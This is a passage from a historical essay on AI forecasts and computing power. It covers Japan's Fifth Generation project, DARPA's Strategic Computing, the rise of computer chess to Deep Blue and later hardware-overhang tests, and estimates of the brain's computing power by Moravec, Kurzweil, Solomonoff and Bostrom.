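The machines nevertheless found few uses, partly because of how they were programmed. In Prolog, the best-known logic programming language, a program that reaches a dead end automatically goes back and tries another rule. This is hard to coordinate across hundreds of processors, so ICOT designed KL1, a language in which programs could not go back once they had chosen a rule. KL1 made parallel programs easier to write, but programmers lost the automatic search that had made logic programming attractive for AI in large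 part, and had to write the search themselves.

Faster hardware could not have made up for a poor search method, because extra speed does little to offset the combinatorial explosion. Translation also depends on an enormous amount of knowledge about words and the world. Nobody had written that knowledge down as rules, so a faster inference machine would still have lacked the rules it needed.

Ordinary computers were also improving quickly. A company could run logic programs on a general-purpose workstation, use the same machine for everything else, and buy a much faster one a few years later. The Japanese manufacturers saw little market for special inference machines. The ministry gave away the project's software in 1992, and researchers then wrote KLIC, which translated KL1 programs into the widely used language C so that they could run on ordinary computers.

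The machines did well on problems that already had a suitable method. ICOT's theorem prover, MGTP, settled several open questions about whether certain finite algebraic structures exist. Mathematicians could state these problems exactly in a few rules, and the machine could divide the cases among 256 processors. Translation had neither advantage, so the hardware came close to its target but did not produce the ability it was meant to support.

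### Strategic Computing, 1983 to 1993

According to the encyclopaedia article *Strategic Computing Initiative*, the American government saw the Japanese project as a challenge to its technological dominance. DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983) proposed spending about $600 million over five years on machine intelligence, and more after that if the work went well. The agency chose three military applications to drive the research: a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help the commander of an aircraft carrier group plan battles.

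DARPA estimated the speed that each ability would need.

| Ability | Goal | Estimated speed |
|---|---|---|
| Speech in a cockpit | first demonstration in heavy noise | 40 MIPS |
| Written and spoken language | 15,000-word vocabulary | 1 billion operations per second |
| Advice on battles | about 20,000 rules | 10 billion instructions per second |
| Speech in a command centre | 10,000 words from any speaker, by 1992 | 20 billion instructions per second |
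| Vehicle vision | roads, obstacles and landmarks at up to 60 km/h | 10 to 100 billion instructions per second |
| Vehicle vision, long-range goal | reconnaissance in changing surroundings | 1 trillion operations per second |

DARPA estimated the vehicle's computing needs by scaling up laboratory experiments. In one, a university robot needed 15 minutes of computing for every metre it moved along a corridor. At 60 km/h a vehicle covers a metre in 0.06 seconds, so it would need a computer 15,000 times as fast. If the robot used a 1-MIPS computer, that comes to 15 billion instructions per second, near the bottom of DARPA's range. The calculation assumes that the corridor program would also work on open roads if it ran faster, which nobody had shown.

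DARPA's planned vehicle needed computers at least 250 times as fast as the fastest conventional ones. DARPA expected single-processor machines to improve by at most 20% to 30% a year, and at that rate they would have taken 21 to 30 years to reach 10 billion instructions per second. It therefore planned computers with 1,000 processors working together, and signal-processing machines that would reach a billion operations per second by 1986 and a trillion within about a decade. The vehicle's computers also had to weigh less than about 500 pounds and use less than a kilowatt of power.

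The programme's best-known parallel computer was the Connection Machine, which Thinking Machines built with DARPA's support. In June 1993 a model with 1,024 processors headed the first Top500 list of the world's fastest supercomputers, at about 60 billion FLOP/s. This speed was within the range DARPA had given for the vehicle, but the computer came late and filled a room. No computer reached a trillion FLOP/s until the end of 1996. DARPA was right, however, that big gains would require parallel machines.

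A fast parallel computer helped only programs that could divide their work among its processors, as Moravec found when he tried his robot-mapping program on a smaller Connection Machine. DARPA had foreseen part of this problem in 1983, when it wrote that existing programming languages generally did not suit highly parallel machines and that vision would need new parallel algorithms.

The Autonomous Land Vehicle was the main test of the vision plan. *The Autonomous land vehicle (ALV) preliminary road-following demonstration* (Lowrie, Thomas and colleagues, 1985) describes how engineers at Martin Marietta joined separate systems for vision, navigation and steering and showed the vehicle following a road in May 1985. The vehicle covered about a kilometre at 3 km/h, a twentieth of the planned speed. By 1987 it could reach about 20 km/h on a clear road, but shadows and changes in the road surface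 still caused errors in its vision system.

Each application had to show progress every year. According to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, concrete goals such as sending an unmanned vehicle across a minefield helped explain the programme to its funders. But a yearly deadline also rewards engineers for getting a vehicle to complete one run on one road. In *Strategic Computing*, Roland (2002) titled part of his chapter on the vehicle "The Tyranny of the Demonstration".

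The expert systems, which stored a specialist's knowledge as rules, had a similar weakness. DARPA thought their methods had matured. It estimated that the vehicle's navigation would need 6,500 rules firing 7,000 times a second, compared with about 2,000 rules firing 50 to 100 times a second in existing systems. But DARPA also wrote in its plan that the slowest part of building such a system was getting knowledge out of experts and into usable form, and faster computers would not do that work.

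The money stopped mainly because DARPA's leaders changed their minds. The mathematician Jack Schwartz, who headed its computing office from 1987 to 1989, thought the agency should "surf" on the most promising technologies rather than "dog paddle", and he did not believe AI was "the next wave". He cut AI funding sharply, and DARPA moved money towards high-performance computing. According to a University of Washington lecture, five people ran the office between 1983 and 1993, and none appointed after 1985 stayed longer than two years. Under those conditions, a ten-year plan had little chance of success, especially when its goals might need twenty years of hardware progress.

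Some of the goals had been modest. For 1988, DARPA wanted a program that adapted to each speaker and recognised sentences with a 1,000-word vocabulary and moderate limits on grammar. Harpy had done something close to that in 1976, using 28 million instructions for each second of speech. Strategic Computing's speech research did better than this, using methods that learned from recordings.

### Results after the deadlines

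Defenders of the programmes argue that ten years is too short a time to judge research. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) points to long gaps between the first research on speech recognition and successful products. It adds that the benefits of a project may have to wait for other advances. Computer graphics, for example, had little widespread effect until suitable hardware for three-dimensional images became common. Projects that seem to fail can also produce ideas that later researchers use.

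Speech recognition is the best example. Kai-Fu Lee built Sphinx at Carnegie Mellon with DARPA's support, and in 1988 it recognised about 96% of words from a 1,000-word vocabulary, including those from speakers it had not been trained on. Like Dragon in 1974, it used a Markov model, which treats speech as a series of hidden states with a probability for each move from one to the next. Lee set those probabilities from thousands of recorded sentences instead of writing rules by hand. Sphinx and its successors also used Lowerre's beam search, which probably became the most widely used way of searching large vocabularies.

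James Baker, who had designed the 1974 system, later co-founded Dragon Systems, which in 1997 began selling a program that took dictation in ordinary continuous speech, with a vocabulary of tens of thousands of words. It ran on personal computers, which had just passed 100 million instructions per second. DARPA had thought that a 10,000-word system would need 20 billion, about 200 times as many. DARPA's goal was harder, because it wanted a system that would understand anyone, while Dragon's users had to train the program to their own voices. Even so, DARPA's estimate for speech was probably far too high, because it had not allowed for better methods.

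Those methods also needed computing, because researchers had to process many recordings to train and test each version. *MINDS 2006-2007 Report of the Speech Understanding Working Group* (Baker, Deng and colleagues) credits the field's progress to developments in five areas: infrastructure (including cheaper computing), knowledge representation, models and algorithms, search, and metadata. The 1971 study group had asked for a 100-MIPS machine to run a speech program, but such machines turned out to be at least as useful for training one.

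DARPA's estimate for the vehicle looks better. Single processors in personal computers reached about 10 billion instructions per second around 2003, and in 2005 Stanley, a driverless car from Stanford University, won a DARPA race over 212 km of desert in just under seven hours. That was 22 years after the plan, within the 21 to 30 years implied by DARPA's figures for single processors. But Stanley followed a route that the organisers supplied as satellite-navigation coordinates, and it found obstacles mainly with laser scanners. It avoided much of the vision problem on which DARPA had based its estimate of 10 billion instructions per second, so its success does not show that the 1983 method would have worked on a faster computer.

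The defence is weakest for the Fifth Generation. The project trained many Japanese researchers in parallel computing, and its theorem prover produced real mathematical results, but no later breakthrough in translation or conversation came from inference machines. Highly parallel chips later became essential to AI, but for neural networks, which depend on arithmetic rather than logical inference.

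Strategic Computing also paid for the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART), which proved useful almost immediately. DART ran on ordinary workstations and helped American military planners schedule the transport of troops and supplies for the Gulf War in 1991. DARPA officials later said that it had repaid everything the agency had spent on AI over thirty years.

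## Chess from a paper program to the world championship, 1948 to 1997

Chess gives a cleaner comparison than the government programmes, each of which changed its machines, methods and goals at the same time. Chess researchers pursued one goal for about forty years on increasingly fast machines, and numerical ratings put people and programs on a single scale. By the usual formula, a player rated *D* points above an opponent should score 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)) of the points in a long match, which is 64% for a rating lead of 100 and 81% for a lead of 250. Researchers can therefore measure how many rating points a faster machine adds to a program, and how many a better program adds on the same machine.

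### A program that ran on paper

In 1948, Turing and his friend David Champernowne wrote the rules of a chess program, Turochamp, that no machine could yet run (Friedel and Kasparov, 2017, *Reconstructing Turing's "Paper Machine"*). It considered every move it could make and every reply, then followed captures until no worthwhile capture was left. It scored the final position by dividing the total value of White's pieces by that of Black's, counting 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight, 3.5 for a bishop, 5 for a rook and 10 for a queen. Among moves with equal scores, it preferred the one that gave its pieces more freedom and its king more safety.

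In 1952 Turing played the program by hand against a colleague, Alick Glennie, taking more than half an hour for each move. The program lost after 29 moves, when its queen took a pawn and was then pinned against its king by a rook. The software company ChessBase rebuilt the program in 2004 and found that its moves differed from Turing's recorded moves in ten places. Ken Thompson, a pioneer of computer chess, wrote his own version from Turing's rules and found most of the same differences. In the final position the rebuilt program moved a rook instead of making the losing queen move, so the blunder was probably Turing's mistake. Working by hand was too slow and error-prone to show how well the rules played. The rebuilt program chooses a move in less than five milliseconds, some 360,000 times as fast as Turing did.

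A computer of the early 1950s could probably have run Turochamp at a reasonable pace. In *Chess*, Turing (1953) estimated that a person needs 45 seconds to count the legal moves in a position with 30 of them, and a machine one second. At that ratio, a move that took him half an hour to work out by hand would have taken a computer about 40 seconds. He began coding the program for the Ferranti Mark I computer at Manchester but never finished. Dietrich Prinz, who worked for Ferranti, got the first chess program running on that machine in November 1951. It could only solve problems in which a player can force checkmate in two moves. It tried every move in turn until it found the answer, which took several thousand moves on average, and it was considerably slower than a person.

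### Shannon's calculation

In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), the American mathematician Claude Shannon estimated how much calculation good chess would need. He assumed that a typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives about 1,000 possibilities. A game of 40 moves by each side then has about 10^120 possible courses. He wrote that a machine checking one of them every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. His figures actually imply about 3 × 10^106 years. Storing the right move for every possible position was also impractical, because there are roughly 10^43 positions.

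Shannon proposed that the machine look only a few moves ahead and estimate which side stands better. His sample formula counted 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. It subtracted half a point for each weakness in the pawns and added a tenth of a point for each legal move. Looking three moves ahead for each side would mean searching about 10^9 positions. At one position per microsecond, which Shannon called very optimistic, the machine would need more than 16 minutes for each move and would still play weakly.

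Memory was a much smaller problem. Shannon estimated that the positions and lists of moves would take about 3,000 bits, less than 2% of the Manchester machine's store, though the program also needed room.

Shannon called the full search to a fixed depth a type A strategy. He preferred type B, in which the program follows only promising moves but looks further ahead, as people do. In one experiment by the psychologist Adriaan de Groot, a chess master considered 44 positions before choosing a move, while Shannon's six-ply search required about 20 million times as many. But a type B program needs a rule for deciding which moves are promising, and Shannon warned that some of the strongest moves look bad at first, such as leaving a piece where the opponent can take it.

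### Minimax search and alpha-beta pruning

Turing and Shannon both assumed that each player makes the best move available. Suppose White has a choice of three moves, A, B and C, and Black has three replies to each. The program scores the nine resulting positions, with positive scores favouring White.

| White's move | Scores after Black's replies | Value of the move | Scores needed with pruning |
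|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1, +4, +3 | +1 | 3 |
| B | −7, 0, +2 | −7 | 1 |
| C | +2, −6, +5 | −6 | 2 |

Black will choose the reply with the lowest score, so A is worth +1, B −7 and C −6, and White should play A. This method is called minimax search. In a deeper search, the program scores the positions at the end of each line of play and works back one ply at a time, taking the highest value where White moves and the lowest where Black moves.

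Alpha-beta pruning gives the same answer with less work. After the program examines A, White is sure of at least +1. The first reply to B gives −7, so B is worse than A and the program can skip the other two replies. The first reply to C doesn't rule C out, but the second does. The program has scored six positions instead of nine, and it would have needed only five if it had scored C's −6 first.

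The saving grows quickly with depth. To reject a bad move, the program needs only one good reply, but it has to test that reply against everything the first player could do next. The number of positions therefore multiplies at only about every other ply. With *b* options at each ply and an even depth of *d* plies, searching moves in the best possible order requires 2*b*^(*d*/2) − 1 scores instead of *b*^*d*. With 30 options, a six-ply search needs about 54,000 scores instead of 729 million. A twelve-ply search needs about 1.5 billion, only twice as many as the full six-ply search, so pruning with the best order roughly doubles the depth a machine can reach in the same time.

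Pruning works best when a program examines good moves first. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, points out that it saves nothing if the program examines the worst moves first. Programmers therefore put much effort into guessing the best order.

Quiescence search, which follows captures to the end as Turochamp did, was another large improvement that needed no new hardware. Hsu cites an early measurement in which a program with quiescence search played as well as one without it that looked four plies deeper. Following the extra captures increases the number of positions two to four times, while searching four more plies can increase it a thousandfold. On those figures, an idea from 1948 improved play as much as a machine 250 to 500 times faster would have.

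### From five positions a second to 50,000

The IBM programmer Alex Bernstein wrote the first complete chess program in 1957 for the IBM 704, according to IBM's *Deep Blue*. IBM gives the 704's speed as 42,000 instructions per second, far below Moravec's "good fraction" of a million. The program searched four plies and considered the seven most plausible moves at each, according to the Chess Programming Wiki, which makes 7^4, or 2,401, final positions. The Computer History Museum's *IBM programmer Alex Bernstein* gives the program's time as about eight minutes a move, so it reached about five final positions a second. At that rate, searching all 30 moves at every ply without pruning would have taken about 45 hours a move.

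The 704's limited memory also pushed Bernstein towards a selective search. Ginger_GM recounts in the Chess.com series *The History of Computer Chess* that the program overflowed the available memory by 200 words, so Bernstein rewrote it to concentrate on promising moves.

In 1962 a program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) evaluated 1,100 positions a second on an IBM 7090 and became the first to play regular chess credibly. Many programmers still tried to copy how people think about chess. Hsu credits Chess 4.5, a program of the late 1970s, with first showing that concentrating on speed might be more fruitful. Special-purpose chess machines followed, including ChipTest, which Hsu began as a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon. It evaluated 50,000 positions a second. A decade later, according to the 1997 article *So IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov*, a leading program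 for personal computers still evaluated only 15,000 to 20,000.

### How much one more ply was worth

Thompson measured the value of speed in the late 1970s with Belle, a chess machine he had built at Bell Laboratories. He had Belle play twenty-game matches against an identical copy that searched one ply deeper. Searching three plies, Belle scored 4 points out of 20 against the four-ply copy. Searching four, it scored 5.5 against the five-ply copy. By the rating formula, the extra ply was worth about 240 points in the first match and 170 in the second. Twenty games is a small sample, and if the weaker side had scored 6 points instead of 4 in the first match, the estimated gap would have fallen from 240 to about 150.

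Thompson then played every pair of search depths from four to nine plies against each other. Each extra ply added about 250 points up to a rating of about 2000, and less after that. This fits a rule of thumb that doubling a program's speed adds 100 points, because with good pruning, searching one ply deeper takes about 5.5 times as much work (the square root of 30), or nearly two and a half doublings.

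From these results, Thompson roughly estimated in the early 1980s that a machine searching 12 or 13 plies could compete for the world title. Belle was then reaching eight, and searching four more plies meant examining about 5.5^4, or 900, times as many positions. Hsu writes that one of his original goals was to see what would happen if someone made a machine like Belle a thousand times faster, which is almost the same factor.

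### Deep Blue

IBM hired Hsu and his colleague Murray Campbell in 1989 to build that machine. The 1997 version of Deep Blue had 30 ordinary processors controlling 480 chess chips. In a twelve-ply search, one processor searched the first four plies, all 30 shared the next four, and the chips searched the last four. Each group of four plies multiplied the number of positions by about a thousand. In positions full of captures and threats, the machine followed some lines to about 40 plies.

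Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, or nearly 40 billion per move. That was 4,000 times ChipTest's speed and some 40 million times that of Bernstein's program, which examined five a second. Hsu estimated that a general-purpose computer would need up to 40,000 instructions to match a chip's work on one position, so the whole machine did the work of up to about 8 trillion instructions a second. IBM rates Deep Blue at only 11.38 billion FLOP/s because that measure leaves out the chess chips.

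In February 1996 Deep Blue won its first game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but lost the match 4–2. Hsu wrote that Kasparov had found its weaknesses after four games and that speed alone was apparently not enough. David Levy, an International Master, had also found the weaknesses of the program Cray Blitz in 1984 and beaten it 4–0, although the two were of similar strength. Before the rematch, Hsu's team put more chess knowledge on the chips and made it easy to adjust how much each feature of a position counted. They spent their time on this instead of on software work that could have made the machine two to four times faster.

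In May 1997 Deep Blue won the rematch 3.5–2.5, with two wins, one loss and three draws. It was the first time a computer had beaten a reigning champion in a match at normal tournament speed.

### The dates people had expected

Simon expected a computer to be chess champion by 1967 because he assumed that existing machines needed only better heuristics. In 1968 Levy bet McCarthy and Newell $1,000 that no computer would beat him by 1978. *Chess and Informatics* records that he won the bet in 1978 by beating Chess 4.7 by 4.5–1.5, although the game he lost was the first a computer had won against a master. IBM's three-person team hoped to have 1,000 chess processors ready for Kasparov by 1992, but the work was too much for a team that size.

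Thompson came closest, because he started from a measured relationship between speed and strength. He named a depth instead of a year, but the year can be estimated from the hardware trend. At Moravec's doubling time of 18 months for the 1980s, a 900-fold gain takes almost 15 years. Counting from the early 1980s gives the second half of the 1990s. Deep Blue's ordinary search reached about 12 plies, the depth Thompson had specified.

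Deep Blue could play only chess, although some early researchers had expected mastery of chess to bring wider abilities. Muehlhauser (2016), in a review of past AI forecasts, quotes a 1983 account of their belief that the essence of great chess play was also the core of human intellectual behaviour. Copeland, introducing Turing's essay, judges that the projects leading to Deep Blue taught researchers little or nothing about human thought. He attributes the improvement in computer chess much more to hardware than to advances in AI.

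### A modern program on old machines

The ratings support Copeland's view of the long rise. Moravec charts computer chess ratings rising from about 800 in 1956 to more than 2,700 in 1997, while the number of move sequences the machines could explore grew ten-million-fold. The gain is about 80 points per doubling, close to the rule of 100. Some of those points came from better programs, so the chart does not isolate the effect of hardware.

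To separate the two, Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, ran Stockfish 8 at the speed of older machines. Released in 2016, it was one of the strongest programs that did not use a neural network. Hippke played about 10,000 games between Stockfish and slower versions of itself, limiting the number of positions each could search. Games against older programs tied the results to known ratings. Hippke then used published speed tests to link each rating to a speed in MIPS and to the year when a desktop computer reached it.

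Stockfish 8 was rated about 3,400 on a 2019 computer. At 68 million instructions per second (MIPS), its rating fell to 2,850, the same as Kasparov's. A 100 MHz 486 processor, released in 1994, ran at 70 MIPS. A desktop computer running Stockfish could therefore have played at the champion's level three years before Deep Blue did, with about one hundred-thousandth of the 8 trillion instructions per second that Hsu estimated for Deep Blue. Hippke's own measure of the hardware overhang is smaller, at 100 to 1,000 times the compute, or slightly more than ten years. It compares Stockfish with the best desktop programs of each period, which used far less computing power than Deep Blue.

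Hippke repeated the work reproducibly in 2021, matching Stockfish at 90 seconds a game against itself at 45 seconds, then halving the times repeatedly. The first halving lowered its rating by only 14 points, but the loss per halving rose steeply at low speeds. The new curve had different numbers from the earlier one but the same general shape. A similar test of Houdini 3, a program from 2013, shows the pattern clearly.

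| Positions per move, before and after halving | Rating points lost |
|---|---|
| 4,096,000 to 2,048,000 | 79 |
| 1,024,000 to 512,000 | 115 |
| 256,000 to 128,000 | 136 |
| 64,000 to 32,000 | 179 |
| 16,000 to 8,000 | 237 |
| 4,000 to 2,000 | 303 |

If Houdini's full-speed rating was about 3,200, it reached 2,850 when searching roughly 370,000 positions a move, or about 2,000 a second at three minutes a move. Stockfish 8 searches about 1,000 positions a second on a 386 computer from 1989 and 6,200 on a Pentium from 1995. The two programs may not run at the same speed, but the comparison also suggests that computers from the early 1990s were fast enough for Houdini to reach 2,850.

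These dates are approximate. Hippke gave the slowed-down Stockfish as much memory as the fast one, which was more than real machines had in 1994. Its ratings come from games against programs, and players such as Levy could beat a program of equal strength once they knew its faults. Even without that problem, a program rated level with Kasparov would have had only an even chance against him. Another doubling of speed would have added over 100 points, so a desktop computer clearly favoured to beat him might have arrived a year or two after 1994, still before Deep Blue's win.

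Larger computers had that speed earlier. DARPA put the fastest conventional machines of 1983 at 30 to 40 MIPS, so a laboratory with the right program and one of the best computers could probably have matched the champion around the mid-1980s. But even Stockfish would not have fulfilled Simon's prediction of a computer champion by 1967. AI laboratories then had about 1 MIPS, and Hippke found that Stockfish's advantage over older programs shrinks on very slow machines. Better ideas could have brought the win forward by about ten years, but probably not by thirty.

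### Whether anyone could have written it then

Developing a chess program that runs on a 1994 computer may still require later computers. Programmers improve a program by changing something, playing the new version against the old one and keeping the change if the new version wins more. Many changes are worth only a few Elo points. Even a 14-point advantage means scoring only 52%, which is too small an edge to distinguish reliably from luck in 100 games.

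This objection is strong because such tests would take so long. At three minutes a move and 40 moves for each player, a game takes four hours, so a test of 10,000 games would keep one computer busy for about four and a half years. A fast desktop processor of 2021 runs Stockfish 8 about 11,500 times as fast as the 1995 Pentium, so it could search the same number of positions in three and a half hours. Moravec had the same difficulty testing his vehicle in the 1970s.

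A developer in 1994 could have cut the testing time by playing faster games, and a hundred computers would have finished the full test in 17 days. IBM could have afforded that many. Some of the largest gains also needed little testing. Quiescence search came from thinking about how people play, and alpha-beta pruning provably gives the same move as a full search. The objection that testing took too long therefore applies mainly to the many small adjustments that make Stockfish so much stronger than programs of the 1990s. Nobody has measured how much of its strength comes from each source.

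It applies much more strongly to programs that judge positions with a neural network. Hippke estimated that one of these, Leela Chess Zero, would reach a rating of about 3,000 on a 200 MHz Pentium, using about twice the compute that Stockfish needs for the same strength. A personal computer of the 1990s could therefore have run a network strong enough to beat Kasparov. But training a neural network takes orders of magnitude more compute than running it, so these programs had to wait for hardware that could do the training.

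## Forecasts from the computing power of the brain, 1985 to 2011

Thompson could estimate when a chess machine would be ready for the world title because he had measured how much strength each extra ply added. Nobody had such a measurement for intelligence in general, so several forecasters used the human brain as their reference. They estimated how many operations per second a computer would need to do a brain's work, then extended the trend in computer prices to predict when such a machine would be affordable.

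If the brain's work takes *C* operations a second, a given sum buys *s* today, and the speed that sum buys doubles every *T* years, the wait is *T* × log₂(*C*/*s*) years. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec estimated that a 1999 personal computer was a million times too weak to do a brain's work, a gap of about 20 doublings. Speed doubled every 18 months in the 1980s and every year in the 1990s. At those rates the wait would be 20 to 30 years, so a personal computer would be powerful enough between 2019 and 2029.

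Estimating when computers will match the brain's computing power gives a date only for the hardware. A forecaster who wants a date for human-level AI also has to assume how soon someone will write or train a suitable program.

### The retina calculation

In 1976 Moravec had based his comparison on the visual cortex and on the number of nerve cells. In the 1980s he switched to the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because biologists understood it well and robot vision programs did similar work. Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, gave the final version:

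- The optic nerve has a million fibres, each reporting an edge or movement in one patch of the image. The retina processes about ten images a second, which makes 10 million detections a second.
- A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
- The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes 100 million MIPS. That is 10^14, or 100 trillion, instructions a second.

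The weakest number in Moravec's estimate is the 100,000, his ratio of the brain's volume to the retina's. He described the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. A full square centimetre of that thickness would have a volume of 0.05 cubic centimetres, making the brain only 30,000 times as large. The human retina actually covers about 11 square centimetres, which lowers the ratio to about 3,000 and the estimate for the brain to about 3 trillion instructions a second.

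In the peer commentary on Moravec's 1998 article, Sandberg compared numbers of neurons instead. By his count, the brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many as the retina. He concluded that Moravec's estimate might be 10 to 100 times too small, but a ratio smaller than Moravec's would make the estimate too large by that amount. Sandberg also estimated that the cortex has 10^14 links between small groups of cells, and that each link carries about 100 signals a second. At one instruction per signal, that comes to 10^16 instructions a second, 100 times Moravec's figure.

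Moravec defended his use of volume on the grounds that evolution can as easily produce two small neurons as one large one. He admitted that the retina might not be typical of brain tissue. Vision matters so much to survival that evolution may have packed more computation into the retina than into most of the brain, which would make his estimate too high. But the retina also has to be transparent, which may have ruled out better designs and made the estimate too low.

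Estimates based on simulating nerve cells in detail are far higher. A Physics Forums discussion quotes John Stevens, who wrote in *Byte* magazine in 1985 that simulating a hundredth of a second of one retinal nerve cell would take at least several minutes on a Cray supercomputer. If it took three minutes, simulating a single cell in real time would require 18,000 Crays. Moravec's figure for the whole retina is about ten times the power of the original Cray-1, according to the Foresight Institute's *HEPP human equivalent processing power*. Stevens's estimate was for solving about 500 equations to simulate everything the cell does, while Moravec's was only for producing a similar output.

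Moravec's estimate allows 1,000 instructions a second for each neuron, which he thought was probably too few to simulate one. It instead assumes very efficient programs that imitate groups of about a thousand neurons. He recognized that nobody knew how to write many such programs for anything but the retina.

Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. He rated Deep Blue at 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of that estimate, and thought it plausible that Kasparov's brain was one-thirtieth efficient at chess. Hippke's experiment undermines this check, because Stockfish reached Kasparov's rating at 68 MIPS. By the same reasoning, Kasparov's efficiency would be about one in 1.5 million. The result of a chess match depends too much on the program to be a measure of the human player's computing power.

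### How Moravec's figure and date moved

In 2004 Moravec listed how his expectations had changed.

| Period | Basis of the estimate | Operations per second | Machine and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | switching operations in the brain | 10^12 | a million linked chips, a few billion dollars, in about ten years |
| end of the 1970s | the same | 10^12 | a supercomputer in about 20 years, with an effort like that of the weapons laboratories |
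| mid-1980s | retina, scaled by number of neurons | 10^13 | $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030 |
| late 1990s | retina, scaled by volume | 10^14 | $1,000 personal computer by about 2030 |

Moravec's estimate rose a hundredfold, but he now had a much cheaper machine in mind because he no longer expected anyone to pay for a large one. In 1998 he asked why anyone would tie up a $20 million supercomputer to produce one artificial human when millions of real ones were available. He thought humanlike machines would make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000, which he expected in the 2020s.

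The later date of 2030 fits his own data. The Virginia Tech computer of 2004 delivered about 1.7 million operations a second per dollar. Reaching 10^14 operations a second for $1,000, or 100 billion per dollar, requires a 60,000-fold improvement, which is about 16 doublings. At 18 months each, they would take 24 years, until 2028.

In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec extrapolated a trend in hardware to predict that a $10 million supercomputer would reach 10 trillion operations a second before 2010, and that a $1,000 personal computer would do so by 2030. The blog post *Review Of Mind Children By Hans Moravec* (2025) reports the same two hardware dates, along with a memory of 100 trillion bits. Moravec expected machines to match people in about forty years, or around 2028, but later writers often give 2010 as the date of his forecast. According to *Hans Moravec*, a page in a wiki about the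 blog Astral Codex Ten, the blog wrote in 2022 that he had predicted human-level AI by 2010.

His recollection of a $10,000 machine by 2020 or 2030 is consistent with the book. A fall from $10 million to $1,000 in 20 years means that prices halve every 18 months, and at that rate the same computer would cost $10,000 in 2025. That rate was faster than the long-run trend. *No Loyalty to DNA*, Leithauser's 1989 review in *The New Yorker*, quotes the book's estimate that a dollar bought a trillion times as much computation as in 1900, which works out to one doubling every 2.2 years.

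McCarthy refereed the manuscript for Harvard University Press and recommended publishing it. In his *Review of Moravec's Mind Children* (1986) he called the extrapolations of computer power "rather dull, though not inaccurate". He did not dispute the price trend, so the two men still disagreed mainly about whether the hardware would lead to the ability.

Moravec allowed some extra time for the programs. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), he expected robots to develop in stages, much as animal nervous systems had evolved, with reptile-like machines in 2000 to 2010 and machines that reason like people in 2030 to 2040. In *Rise of the Robots* (1999), he forecast a robot with human intellectual abilities for 2040.

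### Solomonoff, Kurzweil, Bostrom and Legg

Ray Solomonoff, who had taken part in the Dartmouth meeting of 1956, made an earlier forecast that treated hardware as the easy part. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) guessed that hardware with the computing power of a brain cost $10 million and that the price would halve every four years. After 20 years, or five halvings, it would cost about $310,000. He gave no figure in operations per second. At the prices of mid-1980s workstations, $10 million would have bought about 1,000 MIPS, which is Moravec's estimate for the retina alone. Solomonoff wrote in an afterthought that his price might be 3 to 10 times too low, but by Moravec's estimate for the whole brain it was thousands of times too low.

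His date depended instead on a general theory of problem solving, which would cover learning and inventing new concepts. He thought the theory could take 1 to 50 years, and most likely 2 to 25. Machines that could improve themselves and read English might follow in 5 to 10 years, and a machine with near-human ability in fields such as mathematics might come a few years later. If "a few" means three, his likelier range for the near-human machine is 1995 to 2023.

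Solomonoff also asked what would happen to the price trend once machines could do computer science themselves. Let *c* be the size of the computer science community, counting machines and with the human community as 1. Let *x* be the computing power a dollar buys, and *R* the yearly spending on machines. Then:

d*c*/d*t* = *Rx* and d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *Ac*

The first equation makes the community grow as people buy machines, and the second makes prices fall faster as the community grows. *A* is (ln 2)/4, or 0.173, so prices halve every four years, the usual rate, when *c* is 1. Together the equations give d*c*/d*t* = *A*(*c*² − 1)/2 + *R*. Since growth depends on the square of *c*, the community becomes infinite in a finite time. This takes 4.6 years if *R* is 1 (enough to buy the equivalent of the whole human community in a year at the starting price), 11.1 years if *R* is 0.1, and 21.5 years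 if *R* is 0.01. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down near that point, but he thought a hundredfold increase very likely.

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, is the best-known forecaster of this kind. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection, and estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10^16 calculations a second. He expected a $1,000 computer to reach that speed by about 2020 and a machine to pass the Turing test by 2029. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he lowered his estimate to 10^16 and kept both dates.

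Kurzweil's hardware date of 2020 required much faster growth in computing power than Moravec's forecast did. By Moravec's figures, a personal computer of 1999 did about 10^8 operations a second, which was 200 million times too slow to match Kurzweil's estimate for the brain. Closing that gap by 2020 would take nearly 28 doublings in 21 years, or one every nine months. Kurzweil believed that the doubling time would keep shrinking. If it stayed at 18 months, the gap would close in 2040.

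In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom took Moravec's 10^14 operations a second as the lower limit for the brain's computing power. For the upper limit, he multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal. He gave the product as 10^17, though it is 2.5 × 10^17, and his dates fit the larger number. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 did 1.5 × 10^12 operations a second, about 6 doublings short of the lower limit and 17 short of the upper. Using doubling times of 12 and 18 months, he estimated that hardware would reach the lower limit between 2004 and 2008 and the upper limit in 2015 or 2024.

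Those dates were for the world's best supercomputers, and Bostrom allowed up to ten more years before AI researchers could use such machines. He expected the software to come from neuroscience, and his "wild guess" was that researchers would know enough about the brain's basic principles by about 2012. He also saw a problem with the lower limit. Replacing a thousand neurons with one efficient program might be possible only after someone had simulated the whole brain neuron by neuron, and then the more efficient method would come too late to matter. He defined superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and in a 2008 postscript he put the chance of it arriving by 2033 at less than 50%.

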